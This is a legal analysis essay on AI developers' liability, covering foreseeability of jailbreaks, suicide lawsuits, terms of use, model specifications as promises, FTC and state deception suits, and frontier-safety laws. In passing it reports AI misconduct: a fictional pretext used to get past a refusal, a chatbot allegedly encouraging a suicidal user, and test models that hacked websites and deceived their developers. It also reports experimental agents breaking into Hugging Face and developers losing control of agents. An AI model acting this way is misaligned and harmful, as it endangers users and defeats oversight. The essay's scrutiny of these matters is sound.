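The defense is stronger when a user defeats a safeguard by a new and laborious method. If the bomber spends three weeks writing software that disguises his questions in a way no researcher has described, the developer could reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen this. The developer has a much weaker argument if the bomber merely says that the bomb is for a novel, and almost none if the developer's specification includes an example of that pretext or the pretext came from the model's output.

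This gives developers a reason to leave such examples out, but doing so wouldn't help much, because fictional pretexts are common knowledge among people who test chatbots and the legal question is what a reasonable company would have foreseen. The examples also help a developer in a negligence case if it can show that it trained the model on them. Litigating foreseeability will probably be expensive for developers even when they win. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that when courts examine particular features, such as defaults and safeguards, plaintiffs can demand a company's design decisions and internal tests well before trial.

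### Sharing the blame with the user

Even if the misuse was foreseeable, OpenAI can ask the jury to assign Adam part of the fault. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault among the defenses in OpenAI's answer, and AB 316 expressly leaves it available. OpenAI would have to prove that he failed to take reasonable care for his own safety and that this contributed to his death.

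The defense applies even in strict liability cases. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died when his car's door flew open in a crash and he was thrown out. General Motors wanted the jury to hear that he had been drunk and had not used his seat belt or locked the door. The California Supreme Court held that a victim's own carelessness can reduce a strict liability award but does not bar the claim.

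Adam's age and condition make this defense weaker. Courts compare a minor with a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Some also refuse to reduce damages when the defendant had a duty to protect the victim from self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had overdosed on sleeping pills jumped from a hospital window. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not let the hospital blame her, because preventing such an act was part of the hospital's duty. OpenAI never agreed to care for Adam as a hospital does. But if a court found that OpenAI's duty included taking precautions against suicide, it would be odd to reduce the damages because Adam did what those precautions were meant to prevent.

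OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they ignored him. It could use this to argue that other people share the fault. As in the apportionment example, any share of the fault assigned to people who cannot pay may reduce what the family recovers. But overlooking a teenager's hints is not necessarily careless, and OpenAI would be relying on what a suicidal boy told a chatbot about the people around him. I doubt many juries would welcome the argument.

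### Someone else's crime

The bomber deliberately chose to kill, and the developer would argue that his crime broke the chain of causation between its model and the passer-by's injury. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. The developer would have to show that the act was independent and unusual enough to make it unfair to hold the developer responsible for the injury.

Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits this defense. If the defendant's conduct was careless partly because a third person might act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. For example, a hotel that leaves a guest's room unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the thief. Similarly, the rule against helping with bombs exists because someone might build one, so the developer can hardly present a bombing as an unrelated event.

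*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows that the rule can apply to words. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find its roaming disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to the broadcasts. Courts are more hesitant to impose liability when the third person commits murder. But a chatbot may answer one person's questions about a specific attack, whereas the station had never discussed anyone's plans.

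Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting, on the timing and place of the attack and on his weapon, according to Fortune (2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, says OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She argues in her lawsuit that ChatGPT should have had safeguards that alerted someone when the police might need to investigate, according to PBS.

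According to Law360, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan. Section 449 doesn't require such knowledge, so this argument does not establish a superseding cause. The plaintiffs can argue that attacks of this kind are a recognized danger of a chatbot that answers questions like the gunman's. But they still have to prove that the answers were a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a gunman who learns from ChatGPT when a building is busy could often have learned it by standing outside.

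Courts once commonly treated suicide as a superseding cause too, and they still hesitate to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man sued the pastors who had counseled him before his suicide. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could cite *Nally* to argue that it had no duty to refer Adam either. The case would help OpenAI less against the allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and encouraged him, since a church that did those things would be in a very different position.

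### What the terms of use can do

In its filing, OpenAI also relies on its limitation of liability. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company cites a clause in which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as a "sole source of truth or factual information". To use such a clause, a company has to prove that the person agreed to it, that it covers the harm, and that the law permits it.

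The clause could help a developer against a user who lost money because a chatbot invented a stock price. It is less useful against the Raines, whose main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him dangerous information. Arguing that he should have checked the information elsewhere does not answer that complaint.

Minors can also cancel most of their contracts under section 6710 of California's Family Code, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, disclaimers do not block claims for physical injuries from a new product, even when an adult has agreed to them. An adult's waiver can be valid in negligence cases, for instance when someone signs up for a risky sport, but the California Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a waiver cannot excuse gross negligence in a recreational program. The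 developer's terms are the smallest obstacle for the passer-by, because she never agreed to them.

### Whether the model's warnings count as the developer's

If a talking chain saw told its user to be careful before every cut, a court would surely attribute the warning to the manufacturer, since a saw has no legal standing to warn anyone. The same should be true of a chatbot. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers. If OpenAI wants credit for the hundred referrals, it is hard to see how it could disown its chatbot's other answers.

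A company that presents the chatbot's good advice as its own warning will also have trouble arguing, as a Section 230 defense, that the bad advice came from someone else.

But a referral to a crisis line tells users about their own danger rather than the product's, so it is not really a product warning. An adequate warning for ChatGPT might have read, "In long conversations my safety training can fail, and I may say things that make you worse." Nothing in OpenAI's public account of the hundred referrals suggests that they told Adam this. His parents may have needed such a warning more than he did, because they could have acted on it.

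A company can also undo a good warning by contradicting it. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a drug's label described the risk of a fatal blood disorder, but the manufacturer promoted the drug so heavily that doctors overprescribed it. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the promotion had undone the warning. A chatbot that recommends a crisis line and then acts as the user's closest confidant could similarly undo its own advice within one conversation.

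### Warnings and safer designs

Even a clear and accurate warning doesn't excuse every danger. Comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a maker can reasonably remove a risk, it must do so, because some people will miss a warning or fail to act on it.

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is a hard test of this rule. A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tire warned against doing so and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The tire exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld his award because the manufacturer could have used a stronger rim wire, as some competitors did. A jury could consider the ignored warning, but the warning did not by itself defeat his claim.

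The rule especially suits cases involving suicidal users, who may be the people least able to act on a warning. If ChatGPT could have ended a dangerous exchange or brought in a human, OpenAI would have to explain why it relied on another referral. The rule would still apply only if the safer design was reasonable, considering the burden on everyone else.

The best argument for giving weight to users' choices is the harm done by refusing too much. Adults are allowed to buy knives, climb mountains and read books about poisons. If developers have to pay damages whenever an adult makes a terrible decision after a conversation, they will probably refuse far too many requests, and most of the people they turn away will have had good reasons for asking. A nurse may need to know which doses are lethal, and a grieving man may want to talk about death without a machine contacting his family.

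I find this argument persuasive about what adults may discuss, but much weaker as a defense of encouragement. Zane Shamblin was 23, so his parents cannot rely on the special rules for children in their suit against OpenAI. Their complaint, as Ayanian quotes it, alleges that when he indicated that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT told him to "rest easy" and that he "did good". A chatbot could have respected his freedom without approving of his decision.

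Some designs protect adults by giving them more choices. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted person to notify when they may need support. Adults could choose this protection or keep their privacy. A plaintiff could argue that such a feature was feasible earlier, although someone in crisis might never have turned it on.

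### When a deployer changes the settings

A developer can shift blame to a deployer more easily than to most users, because a deployer is a business that made deliberate choices about the model. AB 316 also stops the deployer from blaming the AI. The developer would argue that the deployer knew its customers and chose the settings, so the deployer should be responsible for the result.

New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus company had declined to buy optional backup alarms, partly because its neighbors would have complained about the noise. A reversing bus then hit one of the company's drivers in the yard. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving out the alarm if the buyer knew the product well, knew the alarm was available, and was in a position to weigh the risks, and if the bus was reasonably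 safe without the alarm in some normal uses.

Suppose a developer lets deployers turn off a default message about crisis lines. If a publisher turns it off in a tool for crime novelists, the publisher would probably be responsible for that decision under *Scarangella*. If the owner of a companion app for lonely teenagers turns it off, the owner is clearly to blame, but the developer may be too. The developer should have asked whether the model was reasonably safe for teenagers without the message, and may have been able to see what the app was for.

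The chain of command helps to separate these cases. A deployer that changes a default is using a power that the developer gave it, so the developer can hardly call the change unforeseeable. A deployer has no power to change a root rule, such as the one against helping with bombs, so if the model breaks that rule, the deployer can argue that the failure was the developer's. The deployer may still share the blame if it saw the failures and kept the app running.

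### Doctors, experts and warnings in between

Developers might also argue, by analogy with the learned-intermediary rule in drug law, that they had to warn only the deployer. Under that rule, a manufacturer of prescription drugs usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. If the doctor was adequately warned, a patient who never heard about a side effect generally has no claim against the manufacturer for failure to warn.

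The rule applies only when the doctor actually makes that decision. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man became paralyzed after receiving a polio vaccine at a mass clinic. Because no doctor had weighed his individual risk, a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the vaccine's recipients. A hospital tool whose answers a doctor reads before treating anyone resembles an ordinary prescription, and the RISE Act's immunity for tools used by professionals relies on a similar idea. An app that sends a model's answers straight to thousands of customers is more like the mass clinic.

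A related defense applies when users already know the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said nobody had warned him that heating a refrigerant could produce toxic gas. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his training knew this or should have known it. Likewise, an engineer who builds apps on language models should know that the models invent facts. But the engineer wouldn't necessarily know how often a particular model's refusals fail after 200 messages unless the developer had disclosed it. A published specification won't provide that rate, because it describes how the model should behave and contains little about how often it does.

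In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the same court held that a supplier can leave the warning to the buyer only if the buyer knows the danger and the supplier reasonably relies on the buyer to warn others. Courts consider, among other things, whether the supplier could have warned the users itself. An asbestos supplier cannot easily label pipes that another company makes, but a developer can train its model to give a warning in every app that uses it, so the developer has less excuse for leaving warnings to deployers.

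All of these rules concern warnings. If the model's design is defective, telling the deployer about the defect does not necessarily protect the developer.

### Who pays in the end

Developers and deployers can also divide the cost by contract. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. The clause does not bind the injured person, who can still sue either company.

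Suppose the passer-by suffers $4 million in economic loss, and a jury puts 75% of the fault on the developer and 25% on a deployer. Under California's rule for economic loss, she can collect the whole sum from the developer. Without an indemnity clause, the developer could then recover $1 million from the deployer and would bear $3 million. If the deployer had agreed to an indemnity clause covering all such claims, the developer could recover the full $4 million. The passer-by gets $4 million in both cases. But if the deployer has only $500,000, the developer bears $3.5 million with or without the clause.

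A liability cap can move the cost in the same direction. If the passer-by collects the $4 million from the deployer instead, and the deployer's contract limits all claims against the developer to a year's fees of $60,000, the deployer bears the remaining $3.94 million. This is bad for safety because only the developer could have retrained the model. Small deployers may still have to accept the cap if every developer offers the same terms.

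The law firm Baker Botts advises businesses to check these clauses now that AB 316 has taken effect, and to ask whether the vendor gives them adequate documentation of how its system behaves. A deployer that gets the developer's test results can decide whether a model is safe enough for its customers, or bargain for a better indemnity. Reading the results also creates some risk for the deployer. If they show that the model often fails with teenagers and the deployer launches a homework app anyway, an injured student's lawyers will use them against both the deployer and the developer.

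## Published rules as promises to consumers and regulators

Developers publish their specifications partly so that people know what to expect from their models. The law sometimes holds sellers to expectations they created, even if they were careful and the product had no defect.

### Warranty and misrepresentation

Louise Hauter gave her teenage son Fred a "Golfing Gizmo", a practice ball on an elastic cord. The manufacturer described it as "completely safe" and promised that the ball would not hit the player. Fred swung under the ball, which flew back and hit his head, causing brain damage. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the manufacturer argued that it had only meant the device was safe for people who hit the ball properly. The California Supreme Court refused to read that condition into the promise and held the manufacturer liable on grounds including breach of express warranty and misrepresentation.

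Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every state, a seller gives an express warranty by making a statement of fact or a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but opinions and ordinary sales talk don't count. A developer that wrote "our model will never help anyone build a bomb" on its subscription page would be in much the same position as a manufacturer that made such a promise about its product.

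A customer who relied on the specification instead would have several problems. The Code covers goods, and a chatbot subscription looks more like a service. People who use the free version have bought nothing, and most subscribers have never opened the specification, so its rules were hardly part of their bargain. The passer-by was never a customer. Some states extend warranties to anyone the goods could be expected to affect, but California left that provision out of its code.

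Under section 9 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a company that sells or distributes products is liable for harm to people or property caused by its misrepresentation of a material fact about a product, even without a contract. The misrepresentation can be fraudulent, negligent or innocent, and the product doesn't have to be defective. In *Crocker v. Winthrop Laboratories* (1974), a drug company had told doctors that its painkiller was not addictive. A patient became addicted and died. The Texas Supreme Court held the company liable because the patient's doctor had relied on its claim, even though the company could not have foreseen the addiction.

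The passer-by might cite *Crocker*, in which the doctor relied on the drug company, to argue that someone else's reliance led to her injury. For example, the deployer might have read the rule against helping with bombs and therefore decided not to add its own filter. But the older *Restatement* covered innocent misrepresentation only where a consumer of the product was hurt, and left open whether anyone else could recover. She would also have to show that the rule was a false statement of fact.

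### Is "the model should refuse" a statement of fact?

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the published code had misled them. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that a code of conduct is aspirational and doesn't assert that everyone at the company obeys it. Although this was a securities case, the reasoning fits an AI specification well, because "the model should refuse" describes what the developer wants and remains true even when the model doesn't refuse.

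Small changes in wording can alter this result, as these invented sentences show:

| Published sentence | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The model should refuse to help with bombs. | The developer doesn't actually want it to refuse. |
| We train the model to refuse. | The developer has done no such training. |
| The model refused 99% of such requests in our tests. | The tests gave a different result. |
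| The model will not help anyone build a bomb. | It helps one person. |

A published statement of what a developer intends is a misrepresentation if the developer has no such intention. If a developer published a strict rule on self-harm while instructing its human raters to reward answers that kept suicidal users talking whatever the consequences, it would be misstating its aim. Plaintiffs would need the unpublished instructions to prove this.

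The case is harder when a developer sincerely wants the model to refuse but knows that it often doesn't. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. That is a good answer if a model breaks a rule in two of a hundred tests, but "not fully" is rather misleading if it breaks the rule in sixty. A reader who sees a detailed rule with worked examples will naturally assume that the rule has some effect.

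### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that a particular customer relied on the claim, or that anyone was hurt. The test applies whether a chatbot is a good or a service.

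The FTC has long treated privacy policies as promises. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly emailed 669 people who had signed up for medication reminders on its Prozac website, and put all their addresses in the "To" line. The FTC alleged that Lilly's promise of privacy was deceptive because the company had not taken appropriate steps to keep it, such as training and supervising the employee properly. It did not allege that Lilly had planned the disclosure. Lilly settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

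Under the same theory, a specification's rule against helping with bombs would be an implied claim that the developer had taken reasonable steps to make the model follow it. That claim would be false if the developer had published the rule and then neglected the training or ignored tests in which the model kept breaking it, but a single bad answer would not make it false. This seems a fairer reading than treating the rule as a guarantee or a mere wish. The FTC would still have to show that the rule mattered to consumers, as rules on self-harm may well matter to a parent choosing a chatbot.

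Victims can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Its main tool is an order, often agreed in a settlement, that can bind the company for 20 years. Breaking an order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. If the FTC ever ordered a developer to make its model follow a published rule, that written duty would become the developer's legal duty.

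### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, as part of a study, how they enforce their own rules and what they tell users and parents about their chatbots' risks, among other things. The agency began a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

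On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

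On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to a spokesperson who did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and it warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies going public list nearly every risk, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic planned such changes. But Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so an order about model design could conceivably require changes to that text or to how Anthropic applies it.

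The FTC has not said which statements it thinks may have misled consumers, or whether it will sue. It is also not publicly known whether the demands mention the Model Spec or the constitution, though a request for documents about safeguards could easily cover both. Asking for marketing materials alongside incident records would let the agency compare what the companies promised with what happened.

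The incidents don't fit a deception case well. According to Curi, several involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Consumers had not bought those models, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates experiments. The FTC could instead argue that the practices were unfair. It would not need a published rule for that claim, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

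### The states' deception suits

Most states have their own versions of section 5, and many have used them against OpenAI. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation and a halt to tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

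Florida's case shows that a state may have little need for the specification when it alleges deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mentions the "Model Specifications" in a paragraph arguing that Florida's courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which allegedly publishes them. The deception count relies on statements that ChatGPT is safe, properly tested and able to handle complex tasks. For its separate fraud claim, Florida quotes OpenAI's line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". An advertisement like that is easier to challenge than the Model Spec because it reached ordinary consumers and describes what ChatGPT does rather than what it should do.

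Florida also alleges that OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through its first-person pronouns and emotive language. If a court accepts this, rules about how the model should talk about itself could become evidence of what OpenAI chose to represent. The fraud claim looks weaker, since Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and a company that merely should have known was careless, not fraudulent. In September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists that request as still under deliberation.

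California's suit, filed in November, comes closer to enforcing written rules. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face over about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it monitored its experiments and ran them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

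If OpenAI did say this, it was describing its current practice, and a court can check whether the description was true. That makes California's claim stronger than one based on a rule about what a model should do. But the policies governed OpenAI's staff and testing, so a win for California would not establish that every breach of the Model Spec is deceptive.

### Disclosure duties written by legislators

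A legislature can impose a duty directly, which avoids the argument about what a company promised. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that users are informed, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The exception is when this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including the requirement to mark AI-generated content, but not this disclosure duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

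The "provider" isn't always the company that trained the model. A bank that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name is generally the provider of that chatbot, although it is a deployer in the sense used here. If the chatbot tells a customer that it is human, the bank cannot defend itself by saying that the Model Spec required the model to be honest. It might argue that a permanent label on the screen had already told the customer they were talking to an AI. Since Article 50 is about how the system is designed, a reliable label may protect the bank better than a rule that the model usually follows.

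California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law puts the duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't one. By default, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break.

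The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the protocol's details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

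Under both laws, a company owes the duty even when the AI performs the act. SB 243 doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed. Suppose a chatbot gives the referral in 99 conversations and misses it in the hundredth. The operator would argue that it maintained a protocol, as the law requires, and that one failure doesn't prove otherwise. The user's lawyer would reply that a protocol must actually provide the referral. Courts will have to choose between the operator's reading, which makes the duty resemble negligence, and the user's, which makes it close to strict liability.

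### Frontier-safety laws

California's SB 53, also in force since January 1, 2026, goes further than Article 50 or SB 243 in making a company's published text binding. It applies to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and most heavily to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

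California's SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, even if the developer never lied about it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Hewlett-Packard could defend its code as an aspiration, but a developer can't defend its framework that way under SB 53, which makes compliance a legal duty.

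Holding companies to their published rules gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be. A company may also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, including the duty to comply with a published framework and the ban on false statements. Large developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require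 annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audits could matter more than the size of the fines, because outsiders otherwise have little chance of discovering that a company has stopped following its framework.

These state laws generally do not require developers to publish a model specification. The frameworks they do require deal with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving biological weapons. The conventional bomb that injured the passer-by is outside that definition, and most rules about honesty or self-harm do not address catastrophic risk. But a developer could bring part of its specification within SB 53 by citing it in the framework as a safeguard. For example, if Anthropic's framework relied on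 the constitution's ban on helping with biological weapons, failing to train Claude on that ban could breach the framework. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear, including in a specification.

The reporting duties have gaps too. California alleges that OpenAI admitted it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. So OpenAI may have had no duty to report many of those episodes.

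The EU comes closer to covering the specification itself. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes how they intend it to behave, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. Regulators can then compare those intentions with the model's test results, which most customers cannot do.

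## Bills that would trade published specifications for immunity

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize large developers that depart from their published safety frameworks. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (S. 2081), introduced in June 2025, would instead give developers that publish their specifications immunity from civil claims over errors that a model makes while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client. Developers would qualify whether or not their models follow the specifications.

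### What a developer would have to publish

To qualify for immunity under the U.S. Congress bill, a developer would have to publish its system prompts, any training constitution, its guidance for human raters, and anything else the model receives that the user can't see. The requirement covers a constitution even if one AI system uses it to train another. A developer that published its constitution but withheld a guide telling raters to reward confident answers about drug doses would not qualify.

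The developer would also have to publish a model card, a technical document that describes the training data, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the standard would rise if competitors disclosed more. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it fails and the fields it suits.

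A developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The scoring guide for drug doses would have to stay visible because it concerns safety. The bill has no separate exception for security. VentureBeat (2025) points out that publishing prompts and known failures would also help attackers, but a developer that withheld them for that reason alone would lose its immunity.

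The bill defines "developer" to include a company that sells a product under its own brand, even if another company created the technology. A firm that builds a hospital assistant on OpenAI's model could therefore claim immunity too, but it would presumably need OpenAI to publish its rater guidance first.

### Which claims the immunity would block

An "error" under the bill can be a false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete output. It can also be a failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do, so a model's false claim about its own abilities would count. The professional must hold a license, owe duties to clients and exercise independent judgment when using such tools. An injured patient might argue that a doctor who copied the model's answers without reading them exercised no judgment, and that the immunity therefore doesn't apply.

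The immunity would also cover claims by people who are not clients. If an engineer relied on a model's wrong load calculation and a footbridge collapsed, a pedestrian underneath could not sue the developer. The immunity would not affect a passer-by's claim against the developer over a bombing, because the bomber was not serving a client.

Besides excluding recklessness and willful misconduct, the bill preserves state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

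A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way that the product fails. If it learns on March 1 that its model gives unsafe doses for patients with kidney disease, it must publish this by March 31. If the model causes an overdose on March 20, the developer is still immune unless its delay was reckless. If another overdose occurs on April 10 and the developer still has not published the update, it loses immunity only when the missing update caused that harm, so it could defend itself by showing that the doctor never read its documentation.

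### A wrong dose, with and without the Act

A doctor asks a model how much of a drug to give a patient with kidney disease. The specification requires the model to flag uncertainty about doses, but the model gives a figure five times too high without expressing doubt. The patient suffers permanent nerve damage, with $1 million in economic loss and $2 million in non-economic loss.

Without the Act, the patient can sue both the doctor and the developer. Suppose a California jury finds the developer careless, based on the broken rule and on tests in which the model often left out the warning. If the doctor should have checked the dose in a standard reference, the jury might put 40% of the fault on the doctor and 60% on the developer. If any careful doctor would have trusted the answer, the developer bears all the fault.

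Section 3333.2 of the California Civil Code also caps what a doctor owes for non-economic loss, at $470,000 in 2026 when the patient survives. The cap protects health care providers, not software companies. The table assumes that both defendants can pay, that the developer has met the Act's conditions, and that without the Act the doctor and developer would split the economic loss according to fault.

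| | Careless doctor, no Act | Careless doctor, with the Act | Careful doctor, no Act | Careful doctor, with the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $1.80m | $0 | $3.00m | $0 |
| Doctor pays | $0.87m | $1.47m | $0 | $0 |
| Patient bears | $0.33m | $1.53m | $0 | $3.00m |

If the doctor was careless, the Act saves the developer $1.8 million by shifting $600,000 to the doctor and, because of the cap, $1.2 million to the patient. If the doctor was careful, the patient bears the whole loss.

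The broken rule matters much less under the Act, because none of the conditions for immunity requires the model to follow its specification. The bill also sets no minimum for what the specification must contain. A developer could publish the rule about uncertainty, disclose that the model broke it in 30% of tests, and keep its immunity. The patient could argue that releasing such a model for medical use was reckless, which is considerably harder to prove than carelessness, though the disclosure would help prove that the developer knew the risk.

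The developer must still disclose the failures it knows of. If it had found the 30% failure rate and left it out of the documentation, it would not have met the conditions for immunity. The patient would therefore still want the developer's internal test results, though the lawsuit would be about whether the developer disclosed what it knew rather than whether it took reasonable care.

### The case for the trade

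*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) gives the sponsor's reasons for the bill. Lummis argues that current liability rules differ from state to state and expose developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She thinks professionals should verify AI output and take responsibility for their own advice, and that disclosure would help them choose their tools. She denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity".

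Another argument for the trade is that immunity would offset the legal risk that now gives developers a reason to keep their rules private, and would lead them to publish their system prompts and rater guidance as well.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill for its transparency. According to VentureBeat, he had three reservations. A company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, perhaps in the riskiest cases. Thirty days could be too long in a crisis. And companies might redact too much, so he suggested making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest.

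### Who would carry the risk

Critics object that the bill would make professionals bear the risk of a product they can't inspect or repair. A doctor can check a dose, but only the developer can retrain the model. The required documentation could also make the doctor's position worse. If it includes a warning about patients with kidney disease, a doctor who relies on the model for such a patient looks careless, even if no one at the clinic had time to read the warning.

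Supporters can answer that drug law already works somewhat like this under the learned-intermediary rule. But a patient can still sue over a badly made drug, whereas the RISE Act would bar the equivalent claim about a model.

A better answer is that hospitals and malpractice insurers would read the documents even if individual doctors didn't. They could refuse to use or insure a model that often left out warnings, or demand that the developer cover their losses. This might work for a large hospital chain, but a rural clinic has little bargaining power. The bill also doesn't expressly preserve claims under such contracts. A court would probably enforce a promise the developer made voluntarily, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

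None of this helps a patient whose doctor was careful. In 1986 Congress faced a similar problem with vaccines. It limited lawsuits against manufacturers but created a program, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A comparable program for medical AI might be affordable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 million dosing questions a year and its errors cause 20 injuries costing $3 million each. A charge of 60 cents per question would cover the $60 million. The RISE Act includes no such fund, which seems a more serious flaw than any of the three Kokotajlo raises.

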